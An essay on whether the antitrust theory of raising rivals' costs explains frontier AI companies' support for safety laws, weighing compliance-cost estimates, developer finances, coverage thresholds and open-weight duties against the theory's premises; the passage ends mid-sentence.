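# How well the theory of raising rivals' costs fits frontier AI markets

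## The theory of raising rivals' costs and its use against AI companies

Raising rivals' costs is a strategy in which a firm gains by raising its competitors' costs, whether or not they leave the market. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983), written for antitrust economists, gave the first formal model of the strategy and listed government regulation among the ways to carry it out. Critics of AI safety laws now apply the idea to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They argue that a leading developer supports safety rules because compliance costs hurt its competitors more than they hurt the developer. Compliance cost here means whatever a firm spends or forgoes to obey a rule, including staff, testing, delay and legal exposure.

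In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an essay arguing that too many people pretend AI cannot threaten humanity. David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", replied that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging startups. Axios' *New AI battle* gives the background to the dispute. The White House had backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Anthropic opposed. After the moratorium failed, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols.

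Regulatory capture is broader than raising rivals' costs. It means that regulation serves the regulated industry, or part of it, at the public's expense. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) uses the term in much the same sense for AI. Sacks's charge concerns strict rules that only some firms can bear, but an industry can also capture its regulator by getting weak rules. Anthropic has faced that complaint too, in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), which criticised the company's leaked draft bill for being too soft.

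Anthropic's chief executive replied within a week in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that tens of thousands of startups are Anthropic's customers, and said that damaging them "makes no sense for us". A firm does not normally profit when its customers' costs rise, but this argument doesn't apply to startups that compete with Anthropic by training their own models. The statement gives a better answer for those startups, which is that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for companies below a revenue threshold and had proposed an early version of it.

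In August 2026, Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, repeated the charge that Anthropic wants rules that only Anthropic can easily meet (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Amodei replied on X that the company tries to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies while *advantaging* smaller competitors". He cited three examples: the exemption in SB 53; a federal testing scheme with harder tests for frontier models than for weaker ones; and a proposal to limit how fast the very best models advance while leaving those behind free to catch up. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate power, but blamed this on scaling laws, the patterns by which a model improves as its developer puts more resources into it, and not on regulation (Ma 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*).

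Sacks answered that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers, with models queuing for approval. Waiting for approval would slow every developer that needed it, including Anthropic, so his complaint is about the total burden of regulation and doesn't address who would bear most of it. The Washington Examiner's 2026 opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the claim about rivals more directly, arguing that only wealthy companies could afford the independent testing that Amodei wants. It also presents his warnings about open-source AI as a request to ban the competition. That competition consists mostly of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run or modify them.

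### The dominant firm and the fringe

Salop and Scheffman compared raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive rivals out and hopes to recover the money later. That recovery is uncertain, and the predator loses money faster than its victim because it sells more. Raising rivals' costs avoids most of these problems. A rival with higher costs cuts its output at once, so the predator can raise its price or market share even if the rival survives. The predator also needs no special cash reserves, and its threat is more believable because the measure can be hard to reverse. In Salop and Scheffman's example, a mandatory product standard may shut rivals out while costing the predator almost nothing.

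The predator can also gain when its own costs rise too. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that the industry-wide wage contract in the *Pennington* case, a dispute over the American coal industry, raised costs for every mine, but most for the smaller ones, which used more labour per ton than their large, mechanised competitors.

The model has one dominant firm and a fringe of competitors too small to influence the price. Each fringe firm produces until its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, equals the price. Write D(p) for the quantity that buyers want at price p, and S(p, a) for the quantity that the fringe supplies, where a is the strength of the cost-raising measure (the strictness of a regulation, say). The dominant firm sells what is left over:

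x = D(p) − S(p, a)

Its profit is (p − AC) × x, where AC is its average cost. Now suppose the measure takes effect and the dominant firm goes on selling exactly x. Its profit goes up if the price rises by more than its average cost:

Δp > ΔAC, at unchanged x

The remaining step is to find Δp. Let the measure add c dollars to the fringe's marginal cost. Let s be the number of extra units the fringe supplies when the price goes up by a dollar, and d the number of units buyers give up. At the old price, the fringe now supplies s × c fewer units. A price rise of Δp brings back s × Δp of those units and removes d × Δp of demand. The dominant firm's sales stay where they were when the two sides balance, that is, when s × c = (s + d) × Δp. So the strategy pays if

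c × s / (s + d) > ΔAC

If buyers and the fringe respond equally to price (s = d), the price rises by half of the fringe's cost increase. For example, a $4 rise in the fringe's marginal cost raises the price by $2, and the dominant firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than $2.

Suppose buyers want 100 − p units at price p and the fringe supplies p − 20. A dominant firm with a constant cost of $20 a unit maximizes its profit by selling 40 units at $40, which earns it $800, while the fringe sells 20. Now suppose a measure adds $4 to the fringe's marginal cost. If the dominant firm still sells 40 units, the price rises to $42, and the fringe sells 18. The dominant firm's profit rises to $840 if the measure adds $1 to its own unit cost, but falls to $760 if it adds $3. The firm can usually do slightly better by adjusting its output, so a price increase larger than the increase in its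 unit cost is sufficient for it to gain, but not strictly necessary.

The size of the fringe matters a great deal, because s measures the combined response of all the fringe firms. If s is only a tenth of d, the same $4 raises the price by about 36 cents, so a dominant firm gains very little from hurting competitors who were barely holding its price down.

The rivals do not always lose, either. Salop and Scheffman (1986) show in *Cost-Raising Strategies* that the fringe firms' profits can rise if the price goes up enough, in which case the conduct looks more like collusion than predation. They also construct a case in which the price falls because the measure makes the fringe much more responsive to price.

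### Fixed costs and slack

All of this concerns marginal cost, but AI compliance is mostly a fixed cost, which does not depend on how much a firm sells. Writing a safety framework or testing a model before release costs the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. There are exceptions, such as a duty to screen every query for misuse, which would add to the cost of each answer. But *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) notes that compliance costs in general are typically independent of output. AI development itself has a similar cost structure. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) reports the common argument that training a frontier model is expensive while asking it a question is cheap, but rejects the conclusion that the industry is therefore a natural monopoly.

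Fixed costs weigh more on small firms because they have fewer sales to spread them over. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that large firms can afford compliance teams, whereas a small firm must pay outside consultants or build the expertise from scratch. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) calls the result "compliance moats" and proposes open-source compliance tools as one way to reduce the fixed cost.

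A fixed cost can weigh more heavily on rivals without changing the market, however. In Salop and Scheffman's formula, a purely fixed cost makes c zero. Firms that stay in the market produce as much as before, the price doesn't change, and the dominant firm gains nothing from the rule it paid for. For the strategy to work through fixed costs alone, a rival generally has to leave the market or decide not to enter.

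Hviid and Olczak work out when that happens. They find that a firm can gain by raising every firm's fixed costs, including its own, if the increase drives one competitor out. In a simple example, the price is 12 minus total output, marginal cost is zero, and the firms are identical. Each firm first decides whether to stay in the market, and leaves if it would do no better than break even. The remaining firms then each choose a quantity (Cournot competition). With n firms, each earns a profit before fixed costs of 144 / (n + 1)², which is 36 for a monopolist, 16 each for two firms, 9 each for three and 5.76 each for four.

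| Fixed cost per firm | Firms that stay | Price | Net profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 14 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 16 | 1 | 6 | 20 |

When fixed costs are 7, three firms earn 2 each, and a fourth stays out because it could not cover its costs. If a rule raises fixed costs to 8, all three firms stay and each earns 1 less. If it raises them to 9, the third firm leaves and the remaining two earn 7 each. Those two would earn more than their original 2 at any level from 9 to just under 14. A firm that could choose the level freely would choose 16 and have the market to itself. Buyers lose each time a firm leaves, since the price rises from 3 to 4 and then to 6.

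The example works because each additional firm lowers profit by less than the one before. A second firm reduces profit per firm by 20, a third by 7, and a fourth by only 3.24. When the drops shrink like this (profit is then a convex function of the number of firms), the gain from removing a competitor exceeds the extra fixed cost needed to remove it. Hviid and Olczak show that this holds for Cournot models and many others. With very many firms, the gain is positive but tiny. If fixed costs in this market were only 0.1, it would have room for 36 firms, and removing one would raise the others' gross profit from about 0.105 to 0.111.

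The argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that a firm can avoid the cost by leaving the market, so the cost of next year's audit might drive a firm out, but money already spent on a safety framework will not. The second is that the firm behind the rule stays. If the three firms are identical, the calculation does not determine which one leaves. Hviid and Olczak argue that rivals will expect the instigator to stay, since a firm planning to leave would have had no reason to raise costs.

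On that assumption, a firm can gain from supporting a rule that raises its own costs more than its rivals'. Suppose each firm has a fixed cost of 7, and the rule adds 2 for each rival and 5 for the supporter. One rival leaves, and the supporter earns 16 − 12 = 4, up from 2. Amodei's reply that a rule costs frontier companies more than their challengers therefore does not show that the frontier companies lose by it. An exemption for challengers is a stronger defence, because a rival with no added cost has no new reason to leave.

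Whether a rise in fixed costs pushes a firm out depends on its slack, which is the profit it expects above its fixed costs and therefore the extra fixed cost it can bear before it leaves or stays out. At fixed costs of 7, each firm has slack of 2, and a 14% increase, to 8, removes nobody. If fixed costs start at 8.9, slack is only 0.1, and a rise of about 1% is enough to push one firm out and raise the survivors' profits from 0.1 to 7. The compliance cost of an AI law therefore has to be compared with the slack of the weakest firm that the law covers. Comparing it with a developer's total spending, or with the cost of the final training run (the computation that produces a released model, as distinct from the experiments that precede it), can overstate or understate the law's effect.

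### What the accusation has to show

Antitrust lawyers faced a version of this problem in the 1980s, when firms complained that a competitor's contracts with suppliers had shut them out. Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, proposed that courts ask whether the conduct significantly raises rivals' costs and, if so, whether that gives the firm responsible the power to raise its price. They expected few complaints to meet both conditions.

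Their example is a maker of wooden matches, one of twenty-five, that persuades two paper clip suppliers not to sell to a competitor. The competitor can buy clips elsewhere or use staples. Even if its costs rose, the twenty-three other makers would fill the gap, and paper matches would still compete with wooden ones. Kahn similarly notes that large restaurant chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow, but that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

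Frontier AI has far fewer firms than either trade, so the second question is harder to dismiss. Unexcluded rivals keep a price down only if they can expand and have reason to. In AI, that could depend on whether they can get enough chips and whether the few that remain would rather compete than follow one another's prices.

Krattenmaker and Salop also qualify the distinction between fixed and marginal costs in two ways that matter for AI. A firm that has not yet entered the market can avoid every cost by staying out, so a fixed cost can deter it just as a marginal cost would. Where firms compete on quality, a fixed cost can also do harm without driving a rival out, because the rival may save money by making a somewhat worse product, which then has to sell for less and puts less pressure on the leader. A developer that moved researchers from training to compliance and released a weaker model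 would be an example.

Put together, the theory and the charge against AI companies require four premises:

1. The rule raises rivals' costs materially.
2. Those rivals hold down the supporting firm's prices or share.
3. The firm gains more than the rule costs it.
4. The firm supports the rule for that reason.

The premise about costs depends heavily on whom a law covers. Legislators usually decide this by revenue or by a compute threshold, the total number of training operations (FLOP) above which the law covers a model or its developer. A rule can also raise the costs of firms that were never much of a threat, which may be unfair to them without helping the firm that supports the rule. Even a rule that weakens competition may be worth having, because a safety law is also meant to reduce harm, while Salop and Scheffman's welfare calculations count prices, output and costs.

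Economics is not much help in establishing why a firm backs a rule. A firm can profit from a rule that it backs for other reasons, and the damage to competition is then the same. It can also back a rule in the mistaken hope of profit. Some motives are neither public-spirited nor predatory. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes research by Bueno de Mesquita and suggests that firms may want common rules because these relieve the pressure to cut safety in order to keep up. Such a firm is acting in its own interest, but it does not need any competitor to be weakened. Hviid and Olczak warn regulators that a company arguing against its own narrow interest may be doing so because the rule would reduce the number of its competitors. A company's support for a rule that will cost it money is therefore weak evidence of either public spirit or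 predation.

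## Compliance costs compared with the cost of building frontier models

An early test of the first premise, that a rule materially raises rivals' costs, came in December 2023, when EU institutions were negotiating the final text of the AI Act. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the think tank The Future Society, estimated that complying with the strictest draft at the time would cost 0.07% of the investment in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and 1.34% for a 10^24 FLOP model. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules than the negotiators were considering, and used these figures to claim that such rules would not hinder innovation.

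For the smaller model, the estimate includes €362,500 for five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries, about €101,000 for an external evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and a quality management system. The first two costs grow with the size of the model while the third stays the same, so the total rises from about €0.8 million to €1.4 million for the larger model. Investment rises from €61 million to almost €2 billion. A developer that invests 33 times as much pays less than twice as much for compliance, and critics of these laws complain about this economy of scale.

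The percentages are probably too low. The Future Society counts the full purchase price of the chips as investment in a single model, although a developer can reuse them for the next one. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) puts the cost of a 10^26 training run at roughly $100 million in 2023. The €1.4 million is about 1.5% of that, some twenty times the published figure but still small. The Future Society also assumes that every developer already employs a red team, meaning people who attack a model to find its flaws. A newcomer without one would have to pay for that as well.

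The estimate leaves out delay, legal liability and the cost of securing a model against theft. Delay may be the largest of these. The Future Society assumes that a 10^26 FLOP model needs a three-month external evaluation and has a 90% chance of failing it and needing a second. If the evaluations run one after the other, testing takes an average of 5.7 months per model. The estimate includes the evaluators' fees for those months but not the cost of the delay to the developer.

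### Newer estimates

Estimates for the American laws are rougher. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) used several language models to estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with New York's RAISE Act, which he opposed. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $395 an hour, a market rate for contract engineers that Rinehart uses elsewhere, the highest first-year estimate comes to about $1.1 million. The estimates are based on the June 2025 version of the bill, which required third-party audits, and New York has since amended it.

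Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed a federal rule that would have required quarterly reports on frontier models and large computing clusters. The department expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). Trade groups called this estimate far too low. One executive, from a cryptocurrency payments company, suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company.

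Comparable figures for California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice are hard to find. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the law would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier developers already follow. If so, the law adds little to Anthropic's costs. It would add more to the costs of a developer that had never written a safety framework. Anthropic's statement therefore partly supports the critics, although the added costs are probably small.

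Some estimates put the percentage much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. Percentages like 17% are a poor guide to frontier models, because most AI systems cost far less to build. A compliance cost of €400,000 is 17% of the cost of a €2.4 million project but 0.02% of the cost of a €2 billion one.

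### What frontier developers spend

The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a frontier model, so the often-cited figures of hundreds of millions of dollars per run understate the barrier to entry. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final training runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing over about a year, and each spent less than a quarter of that on final runs.

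Set against those budgets, three possible compliance bills look like this:

| Compliance cost | Share of OpenAI's research compute | Share of Z.ai's | Share of MiniMax's |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.02% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| $10 million | 0.2% | 4.6% | 7% |
| $100 million | 2% | 46% | 71% |

The same compliance cost is proportionally about 35 times as large for MiniMax as for OpenAI. But the estimates for paperwork and testing are all near the top row, where even MiniMax would pay less than 1%. A law would have to impose some other kind of cost to reach the amount in the bottom row.

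The gap has probably widened since 2024. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Both companies' figures include the compute used to serve customers, so they are not directly comparable with the table. Still, compliance costs of $100 million would be about 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure that quarter.

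Compute is the largest barrier to entry. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front, and OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Developers can rent instead of building, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, but someone still has to finance the data center. Talent is expensive too. Z.ai's staff cost $72 million in the first half of 2025, according to company accounts cited by Epoch AI. That is much more than any of the compliance estimates above.

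The cost of data is harder to estimate, partly because a follower can use distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a better one. Denain and Wu note Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude in this way. They suggest that a follower could skip much of the experimentation by learning from the leaders what works. MiniMax fits that idea, since it put a larger share of its research compute into final training runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it. If followers can catch up cheaply, compliance matters somewhat more, because the same compliance costs are then a larger share of the cost of competing.

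### Whether a small share can still be too much

This section has so far compared compliance costs with spending, but whether a firm stays in the market depends on how much money it has to spare. A compliance cost equal to 0.7% of what MiniMax spends on research compute could in principle be enough to force it out. This seems to be the critics' best reply to estimates like The Future Society's.

Judged by their accounts alone, MiniMax and Z.ai have no slack. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax earned $53 million in the first nine months of 2025 against expenses of $314 million, and that Z.ai earned $27 million in half a year against expenses of $312 million. They survive because investors cover their losses in the hope of later profit, so their slack is whatever further loss investors will accept. MiniMax was losing about $6.7 million a week. A $1 million compliance bill would equal about one day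 of those losses, a $10 million bill about a week and a half, and a $100 million bill about 15 weeks. Both companies went public in January 2026, so investors were then willing to fund losses on this scale, and one more day of losses is unlikely to have deterred many of them.

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data center plans, much of it arranged before the company's revenue surged in 2026. A rule that covered a weak rival and was expensive enough could therefore use up the rival's money long before it strained Anthropic's finances.

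Better evidence would have to come from funding, such as how many months of losses a developer's cash covers, and whether an investor or lender cut or withdrew an offer after a law passed and gave the law as the reason. It would also be evidence if a developer cancelled a model, or kept it just below a compute threshold, because it could not finance compliance. Firms that never enter the market publish no accounts, so the best evidence about them would come from the investors who turned them down. Without evidence of this kind, the objection shows only that rules that cost little to follow could drive a firm out.

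### Disclosure, testing, approval and liability

The laws differ a great deal in the duties they impose, and the total cost depends heavily on which duty is in question.

Disclosure is the cheapest requirement to meet. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a transparency report for a new model under SB 53 covers matters such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's final law allows only 72 hours and gives a new state office the power to write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the office's rules could affect costs more than the shorter deadline.

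Testing costs more, especially for a developer that would otherwise do little of it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Securing a model could be the expensive part. Safety rules can add a lot to construction costs in nuclear power, where O'Keefe and Frazier cite estimates that quality requirements account for 23% of the cost of a plant's concrete and 41% of the cost of its steel. An AI law that prescribed special hardware or guarded buildings might have a similar effect on data centers, in which case The Future Society's figures would be of little use.

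Waiting for government approval can easily cost more than the paperwork. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is about $1.3 billion a week. Delaying a new model does not stop those sales, because the older models stay available. Suppose the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, and Anthropic keeps 40% of the extra revenue after paying for the computing that serves customers, in line with the gross margin that Epoch AI cites for 2025. A four-week delay would then cost it about $200 million. Even if the model would have raised revenue by only 1%, the delay would cost about $20 million, many times the $1.1 million at the top of the RAISE Act estimates.

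This calculation assumes that the sales are lost, not postponed. That is more plausible if customers can switch to a competitor's newly released model than if every developer has to wait equally long. The delay costs Anthropic far more revenue than it costs a small rival such as MiniMax, which was earning only about $1.4 million a week. But MiniMax would need about $27 million to cover its losses over four weeks, and investors may not give a small developer more money until it has a successful release. An approval process could therefore hurt a weak rival badly even though the leader loses more revenue.

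This argument applies to proposals such as mandatory federal testing, but not to SB 53, the California law that Anthropic endorsed, because SB 53 requires disclosure and does not make developers wait for permission. The EU's rules fall in between. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model or order its recall, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets out. A recall would cost a developer much more than a late release because the developer would lose existing sales. Anthropic also treats official discretion as a risk to itself. Its prospectus warns investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

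A developer that obeys the law pays no fines unless it makes an honest mistake. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for OpenAI or Anthropic. SB 1047, the stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have capped them at 10% of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Fines like these grow with the size of the developer, so unlike fixed costs, they do not weigh more heavily on small firms.

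Liability for harm to third parties is probably a greater burden for leading developers, because a model with a billion users has more chances to cause damage. Since liability grows with use, it behaves partly like a marginal cost. A small developer cannot lose more than it owns, which limits its exposure to a very large claim. But if a law also required insurance, the small developer would have to pay a premium in advance, and an insurer might charge it more because it had no safety record.

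### The evidence from European privacy law

Economists have studied the effect of regulation on market concentration most closely in other industries. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked which outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics services, more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law, took effect in May 2018. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, including those owned by Google and Facebook, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%. The overall changes faded by the end of 2018 but persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

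The study shows that a law written for other purposes can favor the largest firms, at least for a while. But the vendors lost business because their customers dropped them, and the study does not measure the vendors' own compliance costs. A website could remove a small analytics tool in an afternoon with little loss. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and the state laws exempt small ones from many duties, so the study's numbers do not apply there. The same mechanism might still apply, since a bank choosing between two models could well prefer the developer whose safety documents its lawyers already know, even if the law exempted the other developer completely.

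O'Keefe and Frazier also cite a working paper which found that the GDPR led about a third of the apps on the Google Play Store to exit, and reduced the benefit that consumers got from the app market by about a third. A small cost can be enough to drive out an app that earns almost nothing. A frontier developer that has raised hundreds of millions of dollars has more slack and is unlikely to leave so easily, though a startup still looking for its first large investor might.

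### AI systems that do the compliance work

Compliance costs may also fall as AI improves. O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they disagree about how much to regulate, expect AI systems to take over many of the tasks that safety laws require. These include running evaluations, attacking a model to find its flaws, monitoring for incidents, drafting transparency reports and corresponding with regulators. If they are right, the fixed costs that burden small developers most, such as compliance staff and outside lawyers, are the most likely to fall.

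Other costs would remain, because an AI system working at a computer cannot guard a data center, replace the human participants that some tests need, or shorten a fixed waiting period. O'Keefe and Frazier point out that no amount of automation would reduce the cost of a rule that bars developers from distributing a model's parameters for six months. Automation therefore helps most with disclosure, which is already cheap, and least with delay, which is the largest cost in the calculation above.

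They also propose "automatability triggers", clauses under which a law takes effect only once software can handle compliance at an acceptable price. In their example, the law would take effect after a federal official finds that a generally available tool can determine whether a model is covered, with error rates of at most 1% and for at most $10,000 per evaluation. A revenue or compute threshold ensures that only rich companies pay, but doesn't limit how much they pay. A trigger would limit the cost for every company the law covers, including a weak one just above the threshold. But dangerous capabilities might arrive before the tool does, in which case the law would take effect too late.

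A trigger could also create a new way to raise rivals' costs. O'Keefe and Frazier warn that a few vendors of compliance tools could charge high prices, and suggest that regulators might require several approved vendors before such a scheme begins. Frontier developers may be well placed to build the best tools. If one became the main supplier, its competitors would have to buy compliance tools from it, and it would have a reason to keep the price high.

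## Which competitors a safety rule would burden

A firm profits from supporting a costly rule only if the rule weakens competitors that hold down the firm's prices or market share (the second premise) and the firm gains more than it pays (the third). Both premises depend on which firms the rule covers. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws for frontier developers, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and Congress was considering several more.

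### Startups and the coverage thresholds

The coverage thresholds of the two best-known state laws and the EU AI Act are as follows.

| Law | Training compute | Annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million for the heavier duties, no minimum for the rest |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | More than 10^26 FLOP | Same as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP for the heavier duties | No revenue test |

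New York's original bill also had a cost test, which covered models with compute costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment defined large developers by revenue instead of compute, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The revenue test helps a startup that spends heavily on training before it has much revenue. It still has to publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, but it is exempt from the heavier duties.

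Most AI startups don't train frontier models. They build products on large developers' models, and the RAISE Act excludes companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). As Amodei pointed out, these startups are customers, but some also compete with Anthropic, whose coding assistant competes with ones they have built on Claude. Anthropic might gain if those startups struggled, but the Act won't make them struggle because it doesn't cover them.

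The theory applies mainly to startups that train their own large models. Under SB 53, such a company with revenue just above $500 million has the same duties as Anthropic, which took in that much every three days in the third quarter of 2026. But a $1 million compliance bill would be only 0.2% of the smaller company's revenue. The EU AI Act fits the critics' complaint better. Its compute threshold is ten times lower than SB 53's, and a startup with no sales can owe the full set of duties, including model evaluations, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Even under the EU law, a firm that supports the rule gains little unless the startup was holding down that firm's prices, and few startups below the frontier do that on their own.

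### Cheaper computing and the power to move the line

A fixed compute threshold comes to cover smaller firms as computing gets cheaper. A 10^26 FLOP training run cost roughly $100 million in 2023. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same run would cost about $35 million in late 2026 and $12.5 million in 2029. Z.ai could already pay $35 million out of its research computing budget. The falling price matters more under the EU AI Act, which has no revenue test, than under the state laws, which impose only the lighter duties on developers with little revenue.

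Someone therefore has to update the threshold, and that power could be very valuable to a leading developer. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law must let an agency adjust which models and developers it covers, since Congress can take years to amend a statute. In California, a state agency only recommends new definitions, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The European Commission can change the EU threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

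The *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let a new official in the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them, so a leading developer could not use that official to bring smaller rivals under the law. The drawback is that the official also could not extend the law to models trained with less compute, even though better algorithms may give such models dangerous capabilities.

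Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes a different kind of threshold in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026). He calls for an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organization for stockbrokers. A model would count as "Frontier-class" if it scored high enough on benchmarks that the body chooses and regularly updates. At first, developers would volunteer such models for review up to 30 days before release. Later, such a model would have to pass review before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Models below the threshold, for example from startups or universities, would be exempt.

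The schedule for updating the bar would decide which competitors the scheme covers. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. If the body sets the bar at the level of the best current model and resets it every three months, a competitor four months behind never reaches it. If the body resets it only once a year, that competitor reaches the bar after four months and then needs approval too.

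The leaders' interests depend on that choice. They lose a quarter of a four-month lead if only they wait 30 days, but they keep the whole lead if everyone waits, and weaker developers then have to finance the delay. A leader that wanted to burden its rivals would therefore prefer a bar that moves slowly. Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the body's funding, and the frontier developers would help design its first tests. He also wants the board to include independent experts and open-source representatives, and the body to develop its own secret tests. Those safeguards would make it harder for the leaders to set the bar in their favor, though the proposal doesn't say who would appoint the board.

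An exemption may also disadvantage startups whose models fall below the benchmarks. Hassabis expects the "Frontier Lab" label to carry prestige, and corporate customers might come to insist on it. Any developer could earn the label, but only with a model that meets the benchmarks.

Several competitors welcomed the plan. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, endorsed it. Firms don't usually support a rule that will weaken them, so Microsoft presumably expects to bear the cost easily. Its support is weak evidence about how the rule would affect developers with less money.

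### Open-weight developers and duties they cannot meet

Open-weight models put the most direct pressure on prices. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, any cloud company can run the model and sell access to it, so its price tends to fall towards the cost of computing. In Salop and Scheffman's economic model, these hosting companies are a competitive fringe whose supply responds strongly to price, because they can add capacity at a roughly constant cost. If their supply responds nine times as strongly to price as buyers' demand does, a $4 rise in their marginal cost raises the market price by $3.60.

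Open-weight models put limited pressure on closed ones because they are less capable. The average gap between the two on Epoch AI's capability index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. Customers who need the best model available cannot switch to an open-weight one, but those who were satisfied with last winter's best model can, and may save money.

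According to The Decoder, open-weight models attract users because they can run a model without sending data to the developer, and the developer cannot change it or shut it down. For the same reasons, an open-weight developer cannot meet some legal duties. It cannot monitor how people use copies of the model on their own machines. After a recall order, it can take down its download page, but it cannot retrieve the copies. If the law holds it responsible for modified versions, it must answer for changes it never saw and could not have prevented.

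Neither money nor automation can solve this problem. The developer can comply only by keeping the parameters private and selling access, which means it no longer makes open-weight models. Such a duty therefore works like a fixed cost high enough to force a firm out of the market. The effect on prices would be gradual, because the open-weight models already in circulation would remain available but would restrain prices less and less as closed models improved.

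The enacted state laws mostly avoid such duties. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased parameters, but it imposes no general duty to monitor or recall a published model. The EU AI Act goes further. The Commission can order a recall, and although the Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, the exemption doesn't cover models subject to the heavier duties.

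Proposals in the United States are more mixed:

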